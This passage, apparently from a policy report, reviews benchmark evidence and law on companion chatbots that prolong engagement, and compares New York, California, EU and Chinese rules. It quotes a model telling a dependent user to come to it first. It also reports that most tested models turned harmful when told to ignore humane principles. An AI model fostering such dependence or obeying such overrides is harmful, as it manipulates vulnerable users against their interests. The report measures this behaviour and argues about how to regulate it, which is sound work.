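| Older Grok Fast | 0.83 | 1.14 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Some conversations went well beyond these averages. When the user escalated in all three ways, Gemini 3 Flash and the Grok models scored above 1.5 by the twelfth exchange, while both Claude models stayed below 0.5. Grok 4.1 Fast told one dependent user, "Yes, come to me first—I'm always here, 24/7, no appointments." A test that stopped after the first reply would have missed most of this difference.

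Models from the same company had similar scores regardless of size. Singh and colleagues infer that this results from choices such as how companies train a model after its initial training on text. If so, companies can change how their models score by changing those choices.

The size of the differences between the models is much less certain than their ranking. The first judge was the same Anthropic model that played the user, and Anthropic's models came out best. The second judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, ranked the eight models almost identically, so bias towards Anthropic's models probably does not explain the order. But the highest overall score was 7.1 times the lowest according to the first judge and only 2.4 times according to the second, which rarely gave a 0. In 7 of 24 comparisons between escalating and control conversations, the judges' scores disagreed about whether escalation had made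 a model more or less encouraging.

A company's instructions to the model can matter as much as the model. HumaneBench, from the public benefit corporation Building Humane Technology, measures how well models respect and protect people's wellbeing, according to Built In. ForkLog reports that 10 of 15 models turned harmful when testers told them to ignore humane principles. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were among those that did not. Even without that instruction, models encouraged people to keep chatting after hours of conversation. An assessor should therefore test the app that customers use, with its own persona and instructions, not just the underlying model.

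Some retention patterns don't appear in a chatbot's replies. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) mentions limitless topics and support for several chats at once as features that draw people into long sessions. Finding notifications and obstacles to cancelling requires a scripted walk-through like the one by Rauh and colleagues. Repeating the walk-through after each major update would show whether a company had removed a pattern or moved it to another screen.

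### What developers promise

Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which the company uses in training Claude, Claude should not foster engagement or reliance that fails to serve a person's real interests. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, a test similar to asking users about regret. Claude may give emotional support to someone who relies on it, while showing that it cares about her having other sources of support. Businesses may give Claude a persona, but they may not use it to manipulate customers against those customers' interests.

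OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, says they should not pursue revenue for OpenAI as an end in itself. Since October 2025, it has also said they should support people's ties to the wider world and avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance.

In CoMPASS, Anthropic's models scored lowest and OpenAI's came next, roughly as one would expect from companies with such policies. These results do not show that the policy documents caused the low scores, because Claude Haiku 4.5, which scored lowest of all, came out before Anthropic published its new constitution. HumaneBench also suggests that models can behave well in most respects and still prolong conversations.

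Both documents mainly cover how a model should behave, but much of the evidence for mere use is about how a company chooses between models. OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o despite its written policy against sycophancy. An assessor can learn more from a company that publishes which measures decide a release than from one that publishes only how its chatbot should talk.

### What the law reaches

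Legislators have concentrated on disclosure, crises and children. The table compares four laws in force in December 2026.

| Subject | New York's 2025 companion law | California's SB 243 | EU AI Act | China's Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling users that they are talking to an AI | At the start, and every three hours | If a reasonable person could be misled; every three hours for known minors | Unless it is obvious | Yes, with reminders after two hours of continuous use |
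| Suicide and self-harm | The company must have a protocol | The company must have a protocol and publish it | No specific duty | The company must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact |
| Minors | No separate rule | Break reminders and limits on sexual content | Ban on exploiting vulnerability due to age, if significant harm is likely | No virtual partners or relatives |
| Manipulation | No general ban | No general ban | Banned if significant harm is likely | Banned if it leads users to unreasonable decisions that harm their interests |
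| Goodbyes | No rule | No rule | No specific rule | The service must stop promptly |
| Changes to a character | No rule | No rule | No specific rule | Notice only if the whole service closes |
| Attention as a design goal | No rule | No rule | No specific rule | Companies may not design services to induce addiction |

The New York law took effect in November 2025, and the state's attorney general enforces it. SB 243 took effect in January 2026 and lets people injured by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation. An early draft of SB 243 would also have made companies take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use them more, but legislators removed that requirement before the bill passed.

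Disclosure is the most common duty in these laws, but it addresses none of the ten criteria. A notice that the character is a program may keep a user from sincerely personifying it, but it does not stop the company from using her, ignoring her refusals or rewriting her companion. People in De Freitas and colleagues' experiments felt less lonely even when they knew they were talking to a machine, so a reminder every three hours may not weaken an attachment. Crisis protocols come closer to addressing denial of subjectivity, because they require a company to respond to a user's despair, but they don't cover ordinary unhappiness.

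The AI Act's ban on manipulation, in force since February 2025, covers part of the denial of autonomy. Kran and colleagues cite it to show that manipulating users to retain them is illegal in some places. But the ban applies only where a manipulative or deceptive technique distorts someone's decision and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A character that says "one more thing" may well distort a decision in this way. The short delay it causes is hardly significant harm, although according to the Act's preamble, harm can accumulate.

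Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys (2027) point out in *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots* that the law tends to assume people belong to vulnerable groups before they use a product, whereas users of a companion chatbot may become vulnerable during the relationship. The AI Act's categories of vulnerability are age, disability, and social or economic situation. A healthy 40-year-old with a good job would fit none of them when she started using a companion, and would still fit none a year later if she could no longer sleep without saying goodnight to it.

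In 2025, Italy's data protection regulator fined Replika's parent company, Luka, €5 million for processing users' data without a proper legal basis and failing to check their ages. The regulator's order two years earlier had led Replika to remove erotic role-play. Data protection law bears on the criterion of ownership because it protects what users confide, but it does not prevent a company from using lawfully collected data to keep adults talking.

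### China's rules on companions

China's Interim Measures, in force since 15 July 2026, cover more of the criteria than the other three laws. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), companies may not design services to replace real social interaction, control users' psychology or induce addiction. They also may not cater excessively to users in ways that create dependency and damage their relationships. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not continue the conversation to obstruct her, which would rule out most of the farewell tactics in De Freitas and colleagues' audit. Users must be able to copy and delete their chats, and companies need separate consent to train models on sensitive personal information in those chats.

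The fines are small. A company that refuses to correct a violation faces a fine of up to 100,000 yuan (about $15,000), the price of 50 lifetime Replika subscriptions in 2023. The maximum rises to 200,000 yuan if the violation endangers life and health and has harmful consequences. A far greater threat to companies is that the authorities can order them to stop providing the service.

Large companies withdrew features before the rules took effect. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* that ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen announced that they would remove user-made characters. Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, told 宋 and 温 (2026), in *AI拟人化新规正式落地*, that the main reasons were the cost of compliance and uncertainty about the risks. The rules apply to "sustained emotional interaction", and Xue notes that people disagree about what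 counts as emotional, so some companies preferred to shut a service down rather than guess whether the rules covered it.

The rules may also have led to the kind of treatment they should prevent. 程 (2026), in *告别“赛博恋人”？*, describes a complaint from someone who had paid to unlock a self-made companion. The app kept forcing changes to the companion's persona without notice, and the user could not find a way to contact customer service. The user claimed to be a minor, and the rules are meant to restrict romantic characters for minors. But the Measures require advance notice only when a company closes a whole service, so an adult whose companion changed overnight could have the same complaint.

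### Whether to regulate attention itself

The New York and California laws and the AI Act let a company choose replies for how well they hold users' attention, as long as it meets its other duties. They therefore do little about instrumentality and almost nothing about fungibility.

One argument for going further is competition. A firm that lets users leave at the first goodbye may lose advertising revenue to a rival that does not, whereas a rule would bind both. Chen Liang, the dean of a Chinese law school, similarly says in 郭 (2026), *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行*, that the Measures push companies away from maximising immersion and user loyalty and towards healthier kinds of interaction. Another argument is that the existing duties tend to apply only once a user is suicidal or someone can prove significant harm, while the practices that the criteria identify begin much earlier.

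The first objection to a law against optimising for attention is that the offence is hard to define. Such a law could forbid faster replies and better storytelling, since both lengthen conversations. Teo and colleagues add that people naturally attribute human qualities to chatbots, and that a companion without any such qualities would not do what its users want. The benefits and harms probably both grow as a chatbot becomes more human-like, so strictly limiting the harms would also reduce the benefits.

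It is also hard to decide which products such a law should cover. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) points out that someone can repeatedly depend on a chatbot to manage her emotions without thinking of it as a relationship. A law about companions could fail to protect her if she uses a general assistant, while a law about emotional support might cover any assistant that has consoled a user. 董 and 汪 (2026) suggest combining a general definition with a list of examples, and considering people's mental state when deciding who needs special protection.

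Enforcement also intrudes on users' privacy. Xue observes that private, one-to-one conversations are particularly hard to supervise. China's rules require companies to detect extreme emotions and signs of dependence, which means analysing the conversations that people most want to keep private. The same rules forbid content that incites subversion of state power or promotes "historical nihilism", and a system that scans intimate messages for distress could also be used to detect political dissent.

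These objections are strong against a general ban on seeking attention, but much weaker against narrower duties. Regulators can check whether an app lets users leave when they say goodbye, respects their refusals, lets them export saved memories and gives notice before it changes a character. They can use test accounts for these checks, so they don't need to read private conversations.

A further duty could address mere use by requiring large companies to record which metrics they based each release decision on, ask a random sample of users about regret and distress, and show the results to a regulator. China already requires safety assessments that cover how long people use a service, for example when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. A similar threshold would spare small firms the expense. Companies might word the questions to get flattering answers,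 so the regulator would have to write them and choose the sample.
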